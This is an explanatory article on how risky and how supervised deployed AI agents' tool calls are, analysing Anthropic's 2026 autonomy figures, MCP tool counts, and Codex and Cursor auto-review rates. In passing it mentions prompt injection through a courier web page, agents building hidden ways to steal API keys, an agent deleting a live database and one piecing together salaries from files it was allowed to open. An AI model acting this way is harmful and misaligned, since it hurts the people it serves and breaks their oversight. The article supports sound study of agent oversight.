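# How risky are the actions of deployed AI agents, and how many are supervised by people?

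## What is a tool call, and what makes one risky?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it causes harm, whereas an agent can itself change a company's database or email a stranger by mistake. Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, and in 2026 AI companies began to publish estimates of how risky and how closely supervised this activity is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that 73% of agent actions appear to have a human in the loop, 80% come from agents with some safeguard, and 0.8% appear irreversible.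 These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted as an action, a safeguard or a human in the loop.

### Agents, tool calls and sessions

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The broad one above follows Anthropic's study and includes any AI system that can act through tools. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic defines an agent more narrowly, as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. A program that uses a model to make the same database query every morning fits the broad definition but hardly fits the narrow one. The broad definition is easier to use for measurement because an analyst can count tool calls without first judging how much the model decided for itself.

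A tool call is one request by an agent to use one tool with given inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The agent's developer first describes each available tool to the model, including the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs in a structured format. Ordinary software then reads this output, performs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may respond with another call. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The software usually belongs to the company running the agent, but Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers.

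An agent usually involves two parties. The provider supplies the model and sees its traffic, and the deployer is the company or person who builds or runs an agent on that model. The EU's AI Act uses these words a little differently. According to the summary in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a provider develops an AI system or has it developed and brings it into use, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. A firm that builds its own agent on someone else's model could be both under the Act.

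Suppose an online kitchenware shop has built a customer-service agent on a provider's model. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked base and that she wants a refund. The agent makes ten tool calls.

| Call | What changes |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing |
| Read the returns policy | Nothing |
| Open the courier's tracking page | Nothing at the shop, but text from an outside website enters the conversation |
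| Search the customer database | Nothing; the search finds two accounts in her name |
| Add a note to the complaint | An internal record gains a line |
| Delete the older account | A record disappears from the database |
| Save a draft reply | A draft appears in the shop's mail system |
| Refund £60 | Money leaves the shop |
| Send the email | The customer receives a message |
| Close the complaint | A status field changes |

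A session is all the tool calls and messages that belong to one piece of work, so these ten calls and the conversation around them form one session.

The first four calls only read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Reading is generally safer, but it can still lead to harm. If the agent looks up the wrong order, every later call uses the wrong order, and the shop refunds a kettle that somebody else bought.

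Knowing which tool an agent used gives only a partial picture of the action, since the same refund tool can pay out £6 or £600. Some tools are broader still. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* notes that when a system offers no direct connection for other software, an agent can operate it through the screen, as a person would. If the shop's payment program had no such connection, the refund would take a series of clicks and keystrokes, perhaps eight separate calls, and only the last would move any money. The action would be the same, but a smaller share of the agent's calls would move money.

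### Four properties of an action

People who call an action risky may mean that it is likely to be wrong, that an error would do a lot of harm, that nobody could undo it, or that nobody could stop it. An action often has some of these properties but not others.

The chance of error depends largely on the task and its setting. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity and exposure to outside systems among the factors that make errors more likely. If the shop's policy grants a full refund within 30 days, the agent has little to get wrong, but if it covers damage "where the customer has taken reasonable care", the agent has to interpret the policy and will sometimes do so badly. The courier's page adds another source of error because an outside page can contain text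 planted to manipulate an agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

How much harm an error does is separate from how likely it is. If an agent refunds £60 to a customer who is owed £50, the shop loses £10. Emailing that customer another customer's address could do much more harm, even if the agent is much less likely to do it.

The most harmful actions aren't necessarily the hardest to undo, either. The shop can't recall an email that misspells the customer's name, but the mistake does almost no damage. A note that wrongly marks her as a fraudster takes seconds to remove, but if the shop's system blocks her orders over the weekend because of it, a correction on Monday may come too late for her to buy a birthday present.

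Finally, a person can stop an action only if there is time and someone is paying attention. An employee has hours to cancel a refund if the payment system holds it until a nightly run, but no time if the system pays it out at once. Unlike undoing an action, stopping it happens before it takes effect, so a one-minute delay on outgoing mail gives the shop some control over emails that it could never take back.

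Sources disagree somewhat on how to arrange these properties. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists reversibility among the factors that determine impact. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) separates reversibility from severity, because even an action that someone can later remedy may do serious harm first. It also separates reversibility from authorisation, because permission to use a tool does not show that anyone can repair a mistake made with it. Separating reversibility from severity is more useful for reading published percentages, because it helps readers avoid mistaking a count of irreversible actions for a count of harmful ones. Formal risk scales combine the properties in various ways. In one case that IMDA describes, the automation company Dayos scored types of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically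 review each step, but not on the chance of error.

### When is a deletion reversible?

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if they can be undone only with lasting loss. The same tool call can be reversible in one system and irreversible in another, so tools can't simply be sorted into the two groups. For example, after the customer's older account is deleted, an employee can restore it in a minute if the database keeps a full copy of deleted records, but if it keeps none, the order history and any store credit are lost.

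Even a backup may not be enough. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is to restore it already has the authority to do so, without another person's intervention.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the shop backs up its database every night and only its database engineer can restore a backup. Then the shop can undo the agent's deletion, but the agent can't. If the customer used the account to place an order this morning, last night's backup doesn't contain that order. And if the engineer restores the entire database, he may erase whatever his colleagues have entered since the backup.

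The refund is an in-between case. The shop probably can't pull the £60 back out of the customer's bank account, but it can ask her to return the money. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish such compensation, which leaves some difference from the original state, from restoration. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on the case, and if the customer refuses to return the money, the shop is left with a loss.

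*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for describing undo in terms of consequences as well as commands, because reverting a file on one computer does not retract a published release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. Similarly, if the shop deletes the email from its sent folder, the customer has still read it, and if it promised her a free replacement, she may hold the shop to it.

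### Three forms of supervision

The shop can have an employee approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the result.

With approval, the software pauses before the refund and shows the employee a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one action before it runs. Nothing happens until she answers. When she watches instead, the agent carries on by default and she steps in if something looks wrong. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. They regard this as a difference in kind, because an inattentive employee at a gate holds up the refund, whereas an inattentive employee at a switch lets it through. (An employee who approves every prompt without reading it lets it through as well.)

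Review happens after the agent's action has taken effect. On Friday afternoon, the employee reads a sample of the week's emails, finds that the agent has been too generous with refunds, and tightens its instructions. This improves next week's refunds but doesn't change those already issued, unless the shop can reverse them. If every email waits in a queue until the employee releases it, her check is an approval, however late in the day she does it.

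*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one call, while a person who sees every call may miss the important one among hundreds. The employee who agrees to "refund the customer and reply" has not seen the amount of the refund. The paper classes asking her after the money has gone as notification rather than control.

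Deployers can mix the three. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, describes systems that run on their own but stop and call for a person when they meet a trigger, such as an irreversible operation or sensitive data. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise reserves confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation. Under that approach, the shop's agent would read the policy unattended and stop for confirmation before issuing the refund.

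### Humans in the loop and safeguards

"Human in the loop" has narrower and broader meanings. Baum and Laux consider a person in the loop only if the process cannot produce its output without her, so an employee who watches and can interrupt is "on" the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term for people who actively take part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, validating output or making decisions. Anthropic's figure covers calls that appear to have a human in the loop "in some way". In the published shares, the term is best read broadly, as a person who directs, approves or can correct the agent while it works.

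In customer service, it is unclear whether the customer counts as a person supervising the agent. She started the session and may answer the agent's questions, so in a sense she directs it, but she is in no position to notice that it is deleting the wrong account. Anthropic acknowledges the general difficulty that many transcripts contain text from a person who is not actively steering the agent.

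A safeguard is any limit on an agent, whether or not a person is involved when it acts. IMDA distinguishes access controls, which limit what the agent can see, use or change, from guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour, and from requirements for human approval. Only the last puts a person in the loop. If the shop's payment system rejects any refund above £100, that is a safeguard with no human in the loop. An employee who gives the agent instructions all afternoon is in the loop, but there is almost no safeguard if the agent has unrestricted access to the database and never asks for approval.

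*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction between an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it has, and its autonomy, which is how far it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The shop could reduce the agent's agency by removing the refund tool, or reduce its autonomy by keeping the tool but requiring a signature.

### What the provider can see

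A provider can observe more of this when the agent is its own product. Claude Code, a coding agent, is Anthropic's own product, so the company can link requests into whole sessions. It can then measure how long the agent works before it stops, how often users let it run without manual approval and how often they interrupt it. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, which limits what these measurements show about agents doing other work.

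The kitchenware shop would instead use the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. API traffic comes from thousands of customers in many lines of business, but the provider sees far less of each customer's activity. When the agent calls the refund tool, Anthropic could examine that call along with the conversation so far and the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so its API study analyzes individual tool calls.

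The provider also can't see most of the shop's own software. Anthropic explains that when a business runs its own tools, the model receives each tool's description and the result it returns, but never the code in between. The provider can therefore see an instruction in the system prompt not to refund more than £100. A £100 cap inside the payment software is probably a stronger safeguard, but the provider can't see it unless the tool's description or a returned error mentions it. The provider also can't see the nightly backup that would make the deletion reversible, or an employee who checks each email after the agent has "sent" it. It may not even know whether the shop's customer exists. If the shop were testing its agent on invented complaints with a dummy payment system, the refund call could look exactly like a real one.

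## What share of tool calls is irreversible or supervised?

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls its customers' agents made through its public API between late 2025 and early 2026 were irreversible, 73% had a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with a safeguard. Claude inferred these shares from the text the agents sent to Anthropic, so they depend on what that text reveals and how Claude read it.

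### How Claude labelled the calls

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. Claude read each call in its context and judged what kind of work it belonged to, how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and how risky the action was. If the text didn't contain enough information, Claude could choose an answer such as "not inferable" or "other".

If the sample included the kitchenware shop's email about the cracked kettle, Claude would see the shop's standing instructions, the customer's complaint, the eight earlier tool calls and the text of the email. It would probably label the work as customer service. It would probably also label the action as irreversible, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

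Anthropic's privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sampled calls, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. With Claude's help, they also grouped similar actions into clusters, such as "retrieve patient records", and published descriptions of some clusters instead of the calls.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the company's research tool, Anthropic Insights, summarizes answers to questions. For open-ended questions, the tool groups similar answers and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts. For questions with multiple-choice or numeric answers, the tool counts the answers.

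The February study probably used the same tool, though it mentions only a "privacy-preserving tool". If so, the 80%, 73% and 0.8% are plain counts, and the minimum group size affects only the clusters. A task that only a handful of customers give their agents would not appear among the clusters, however dangerous it is.

Anthropic put its classification prompts, exact definitions and validation results in a separate PDF appendix. The post that reports the shares explains safeguards, irreversible actions and levels of complexity by example, and describes human involvement only loosely. From the post alone, it is unclear whether a refund counts as irreversible if the shop could ask for the money back, or whether a customer who types a complaint counts as a human in the loop.

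### What each share counts

Anthropic counts a call towards the 80% if it comes from an agent that appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. On this wording, the safeguard doesn't have to apply to the call itself. If the kitchenware shop requires an employee to approve refunds, all ten calls in the session would count, including the deletion of the customer's older account, which nobody has to approve.

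The safeguard can also be weak. An agent that can change anything on a company's servers but must ask before it deletes a database counts the same as one that works on an isolated test machine.

A tool call counts towards the 73% if a human appears to be in the loop "in some way". That human could be an employee who reads and approves a refund, or a programmer who typed a request twenty minutes ago and has since stepped away while the agent works. Only the employee is in a position to stop the particular call.

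Human approval is both a safeguard and a form of human involvement, so the two groups of calls overlap. Their shares, 80% and 73%, add up to 153%, so at least 53% of calls must be in both groups. The share with neither a safeguard nor human involvement could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

Unlike the other shares, the 0.8% for irreversible calls describes the action itself. It comes to roughly 8,000 calls in a sample of this size. Anthropic's post doesn't report how many of these had a human in the loop, and the overall shares aren't enough to work it out. Since 27% of all calls apparently lacked a human, people could have been involved in all of the irreversible calls or in none of them.

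Many of the other 99.2% of tool calls only read a file or look something up, so there is nothing to undo, although Anthropic's post describes most agent actions as "low-risk and reversible". In the kettle session, four calls out of ten changed nothing. It would be more informative to know what share of the calls that change something are irreversible. That share would be higher than 0.8%, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

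Random sampling adds very little error to these numbers. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* calls, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.008 and *n* = 998,481, this is about 0.009 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to have moved the estimate by more than 0.02 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from what Claude could see and how it applied the definitions.

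In a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) wrote that whether an action is consequential often depends on context the model cannot see. The letter was about agents that flag their own dangerous actions, but a model that labels another agent's calls has the same difficulty.

### Mostly software

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Anthropic names business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce among the other uses, each with no more than a few percent of the calls. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is exaggerated, because about half of the calls were spread over many other kinds of work.

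This mix helps explain why the irreversible share is so low. A coding agent spends much of its time reading files, editing them and running tests, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code. In the kettle session, one of the ten calls is an email to a customer. Counting only that email, the session's irreversible share is 10%, more than twelve times the overall figure. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make long series of calls, as coding agents do when they edit files repeatedly.

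The owner of a customer-service agent can therefore learn very little from the 0.8% figure. If customer service made up 4% of the calls and a tenth of its calls were irreversible, it would contribute only 0.4 percentage points to the overall share, which could still be 0.8%. Similarly, a bank's agents could work unsupervised all night and barely change the 73% figure for supervision, because most of the work it covers is other people's.

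### Less human involvement in complex tasks

Human involvement appeared to be less common on more complex tasks. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks. Anthropic's examples of high-complexity tasks are writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) and autonomously finding zero-day exploits (ways to attack flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about).

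Minimal-complexity tasks also seem to account for a minority of the calls in the sample. If at least 67% of calls on harder tasks had human involvement, then minimal-complexity tasks make up at most about 30% of the sample, because a larger share would push the overall rate of human involvement above 73%.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. One is that the more steps a task has, the harder it is for a person to approve each of them. Someone who asks for a one-line correction can easily check the resulting edit, but an agent that writes a compiler may make thousands of edits, and reading them one at a time would be of little use.

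The other explanation is how experienced the users are. In Claude Code, experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users do, and they may also give it harder tasks. If API users behave the same way, complex tasks would have less human involvement even if they were no harder to supervise. Anthropic couldn't check this because it can't measure how experienced API users are.

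The practical explanation seems stronger for API traffic. The length of a task matters to anyone who has to supervise it, but many API agents have no individual user who gradually learns to trust them. At the kitchenware shop, a developer decides in advance which actions need approval, and the customer who writes in about her kettle has no say.

Part of the gap might also come from the labels. Claude judged both how complex a task was and how involved a human was from the same text. If it took an agent's working alone as a sign of complexity, the two labels would be correlated even if people were just as involved in complex tasks as in simple ones. One of the study's examples of a complex task includes the word "autonomously", which adds to this concern. Security tests could also add to the gap, since they can be both difficult and fully automated.

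### Is 73% a maximum?

Anthropic says its estimates of human involvement should be read as an upper bound. When the researchers checked some of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen with an agent that moderates online comments, because its conversation is full of messages from people who aren't telling it what to do.

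In another footnote, Anthropic says it also expects 80% to be an upper bound on the share of calls with "direct human oversight", because Claude often overestimated human involvement. The 80% is an odd choice because it covers calls from agents with any safeguard, including safeguards such as restricted permissions that need no human. Perhaps Anthropic used it because safeguards include required approvals, or perhaps the footnote should have given the 73%. Either way, 73% is the better limit to use for human involvement because it is lower.

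Even so, the 73% figure is an upper limit only on human involvement that is visible in the API traffic. Anthropic also warns that a person may review the work of a seemingly autonomous agent later, outside the data available to Claude. The published share is too high if it includes false detections, but it also misses these reviewers, so it could understate total human supervision. Without knowing how common each error is, we can't be certain that the true share of supervised calls is below 73%.

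### Scores for risk and autonomy

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy, on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a failure would have no consequences, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following a person's explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within each cluster.

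As defined, the risk score mainly measures how much harm an error would do and leaves out how likely the error is. The autonomy score doesn't measure supervision. An agent could get a low autonomy score because it follows detailed instructions that somebody wrote last month, even if nobody is watching it today.

Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of giving it fixed criteria for each level. The scores could therefore reflect features of an action that the researchers hadn't thought of, but a single score has no clear meaning. A 4 doesn't correspond to any particular sum of money or chance of injury, and it isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. For this reason, Anthropic presents the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

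The study lists ten clusters from the extremes of the two scales:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
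| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Simulating attacks that steal credentials and gain extra privileges | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

(An API key is a secret code that gives software access to an account, so a thief who has the key can use the account too.)

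Anthropic plotted the average risk and autonomy of every cluster large enough to publish. Most clusters have low risk but vary widely in autonomy. Those with autonomy scores of 3 to 4 include agents that book restaurants or make small changes to code. Those above 6 include agents that sort customer-service requests or enter machine-learning models in data science competitions. Only a few clusters have both high risk and high autonomy.

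The plot suggests that independence and danger don't usually go together. For example, an agent can check a server every five minutes entirely by itself, and little happens if it makes a mistake. But the points represent clusters of different sizes, so the number of points in a corner doesn't show how many calls are there. An average can also hide a few dangerous calls among many harmless ones. If eight calls in a cluster of ten score 1 and the other two score 7, the average is 2.2.

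### Do the scores look right?

That is the average for cryptocurrency trades, and it looks low. An agent trading real money can lose it within minutes and can't simply take the trade back. Yet the cluster scores below the 3.6 for deploying bug fixes and only half a point above the 1.7 for meeting reminders.

The low scores may have innocent explanations. Some of the agents may have traded very small sums. Others may not have traded at all, since Anthropic says it cannot tell whether the trades Claude orders are carried out. If Claude could see from the instructions that an account held play money, a low score would be correct.

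But Claude doesn't seem to have given every simulation a lower risk score. The cluster about stealing API keys has the highest risk in the table, even though Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample are evaluations, meaning tests of how a model behaves. Perhaps the trading simulations were openly labelled, while the security tests were designed to look real. Or perhaps the sinister wording of the security tasks led Claude to score them higher. In any case, the 2.2 is poor evidence that letting an agent trade with real money is safe.

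The score of 4.4 for patient records is easier to defend. Retrieving a record changes nothing, but if the agent shows a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure. Claude evidently considered the kind of data as well as whether the call changed anything. The low autonomy score of 3.2 also makes sense, since these agents fetch records for users who ask for them.

The fire emergency cluster is harder to judge because it combines two activities. A mistake by an agent responding to a real fire could kill people, while a mistake by an agent explaining how to store a fire extinguisher probably couldn't. The average of 3.6 may not describe either activity well.

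An irreversible action can have a low risk score. Meeting reminders have an average risk of 1.7, but they are messages that the sender can't take back, much like Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action. If Claude labelled them the same way, they would be among the 0.8% of tool calls counted as irreversible. That group might not include tool calls involving patient records, even though their risk score is 4.4.

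The cluster names also call for some caution. Claude writes them, and Anthropic warns in the August appendix that the cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. One reason is that the prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The original names of both security clusters in the February study include the phrase "disguised as legitimate development", which attributes an intention that Claude could only guess at. If that study used a similar prompt, the prompt may partly explain the phrase.

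### What the traffic leaves out

All of these results come from one company. Agents that run on other companies' models may do different work under different supervision, and Anthropic told NIST that no single company's users are representative. The shares reported here could be too high or too low for agents in general, because the mix of actions depends on who the customers are. File edits will be more common at a company whose models are popular with programmers, and refunds at one that sells mainly to call centres.

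Anthropic also analysed each call separately. Claude could read the conversation that led up to a call, but the researchers couldn't follow an agent's work from start to finish and assess the combined effect of its calls.

Scoring tool calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Anthropic's letter to NIST gives an example, though for another purpose. An agent with no access to a company's personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and job offers left in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to open. A reviewer who scored each call separately might give every one a low risk score and label none irreversible, even though together the calls revealed the salaries.

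Anthropic also can't separate evaluations from real use. Several of the riskiest clusters appear to be security tests, and removing them would probably make the remaining traffic look less dangerous. The effect on the human-involvement rate is harder to predict. Some tests involve no human, which lowers the rate, but in others a second model plays the user, which could raise the rate if Claude mistakes that model for a human.

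The figures also cover only a few months. Anthropic expects agents with extreme levels of risk or autonomy to become more common as people use them outside software, and it planned to extend the analysis over time. The use of agents has grown since then. In a later report on Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

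That report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also let three outside research groups study samples of conversations from April and May 2026, but left API customers out of that project. Neither set of results updates the 80%, 73% or 0.8% figures.

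## What do other measurements of agent activity show?

Anthropic's percentages describe a few months of traffic through only its own API. Other measurements are based on different data, such as the tools that developers install for their agents or the moments when a coding agent has to ask for permission. They cover activity that Anthropic can't see, but their percentages count different things and are easy to confuse with Anthropic's.

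### The tools that developers install

In March 2026, Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published a study of 177,436 publicly available agent tools. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools that any agent supporting the standard can use. If the kitchenware shop's courier published such a server, the shop could install it instead of building its own connection to the tracking data.

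Stein used Claude to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan with it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning also labelled samples of the tools and servers, and they agreed with Claude on the type of tool 81% of the time.

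Action tools make up 36% of the published tools, but their share of use, which Stein estimates from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent called its tools. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a developer installs a browser server with 15 action tools and 5 perception tools, and a search server with a single perception tool. These installations count as 21 tool uses, of which 15 (71%) are actions, even if the agent only searches.

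The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study. They leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. They also seem to overrepresent programmers, as software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, a registry that also counts remote servers.

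The results depend heavily on a few popular servers, since the top 1% account for 79% of downloads from NPM, the main library of JavaScript packages, and 43% of those from PyPI, its Python equivalent. Monthly downloads also grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in early 2026, so the early percentages are based on few installations. The upward trend is probably real, since the increase is large and also appears among company-made tools, but 65% is a poor estimate of the share of tool calls that change something.

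### Stakes borrowed from occupations

Stein estimates how consequential these tools are using scores for occupations that do similar work. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100. Claude matches each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, and the tool gets the score of the occupation that performs that task. Stein classes scores under 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and over 75 as high.

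Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with far more tools than other high-stakes work. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. However, the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payments probably didn't become a larger part of the total. (This comparison is rough, because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.)

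The scale's main weakness is that it scores jobs rather than individual actions, so everything an agent does with a tool gets the same score. Stein's example of a high-stakes tool in worldwide use is a server that manages permissions in Google Workspace and sends emails. An agent could use this server to send a meeting reminder, which is among the least risky activities in Anthropic's study.

The scale's ratings can also be too low. Systems administration is rated medium-stakes, yet Stein cites a case in which an agent deleted a company's live database. Ratings for medical tools are more likely to be too high, because the tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A browser tool doesn't belong to any one occupation, since people in almost every job use a browser.

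Matching tools to tasks adds more error. Human labellers agreed with Claude on a tool's broad field of work 74% of the time, but the stakes scores depend on matches to specific tasks, which Stein considers less reliable. Stein leaves the numbers off the stakes axis of the main chart because the absolute values are "meaningless and imprecise", so fixed cut-offs at 50 and 75 are hard to defend. The scale is still useful for spotting fields, such as finance, where agents are gaining consequential tools, but it can't show how many consequential actions agents take or whether anyone can undo them.

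### More action tools, few irreversible actions

The rise in action tools is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of API calls are irreversible, because most of the changes that coding agents make with these tools are easy to undo. Assuming only calls that change something can be irreversible, about 1.2% of those calls would be irreversible if they made up 65% of API calls, and about 3% if they made up 27%. Both figures are believable for traffic that consists largely of file edits and tests.

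The two figures also describe different stages of an agent's work. The action share counts a browser tool when a developer installs it, even if the agent never submits a form.

The spread of browser tools is still a reason to expect more irreversible actions, because an agent with a browser can place orders and post messages on sites its developer never considered. But Anthropic has published only one estimate of the irreversible share, so readers can't tell whether that share rose as action tools spread.

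### How often Codex asks to leave its sandbox

OpenAI has published figures on Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and what it can connect to. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the internet. It has to ask permission for most other actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in which a second model, instead of a person, reviews an agent's requests to leave the sandbox and allows or blocks each action. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests. Including the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions effectively went ahead.

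These two figures imply how often Codex asked. If *s* is the share of actions that involved a request, and every refusal came from such a request, then

*s* × 0.9% = 0.07%, so *s* = 0.07 / 0.9 ≈ 7.8%,

or about 8%. Both percentages are rounded, so the result could be anywhere from about 7% to 9%.

An example from Trębacz and colleagues fits this well. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 (7.2%) go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses 7. All the refusals come from requests, as the derivation assumes. OpenAI calls the example illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the setting, so it supports the arithmetic but is not an independent measurement.

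After four of the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. A person therefore makes 3 decisions per 10,000 actions, compared with 720 under manual approval. Yet all 10,000 actions could count as having a human in the loop under Anthropic's broad definition if an engineer was directing the work.

A request to leave the sandbox isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists visits to a new website and edits outside the permitted folders among the actions that need review. Many such requests are routine, such as fetching Google's home page. But Codex could ruin a day's work inside the permitted folders without asking for approval.

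The 8% also depends on how people configure Codex. OpenAI lets Codex run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI, 2026). Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users went much further and allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any Python program. Such exemptions reduce the number of approval requests without making the agent's actions any safer.

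Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% "against user-approved queries", so it seems to be the share of requests already approved by users that the reviewer also approved. If so, it leaves out the requests that users refused. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the reviewer would let through, which OpenAI tested separately with invented cases.

### Block rates at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, more than four times the 0.9% at OpenAI. This difference doesn't show that Cursor's agents are riskier or that its reviewer is stricter.

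Measurements of automated review depend heavily on which actions reach the reviewer. Cursor's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, explains that calls on an allowlist run immediately, calls that can be sandboxed run in a sandbox, and the rest go to the reviewer. Similarly, in Anthropic's Claude Code, file reads and searches never reach the automated reviewer.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them should be blocked. If the earlier steps let 900 harmless actions through, the reviewer sees the other 100 and should block 10% of them. If the earlier steps let only 500 through, the reviewer sees 500 and should block 2%, even though the agent has done the same things.

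Cursor also reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. This can't be compared with a share of actions without knowing how many actions each chat has. For example, if every chat had 50 actions and users were interrupted once in 7 out of 100 chats, they would be interrupted for 7 out of 5,000 actions, or 0.14%.

How often an agent stops depends heavily on its environment. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed agents. The sandbox lets agents do more without asking, so approvals can fall because of a new technical limit as well as because a user has stopped paying attention.

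### How many steps before a person intervenes?

The figures from OpenAI and Cursor cover only coding agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 developers between July and October 2025 about agents in 26 fields, including finance and healthcare. They concentrated on 86 systems that were in regular use or being piloted. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how long their agents work alone, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

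Developers often keep the runs short on purpose. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 had built their agents to follow a workflow that the team set in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. The teams gave up some capability to make their agents more reliable.

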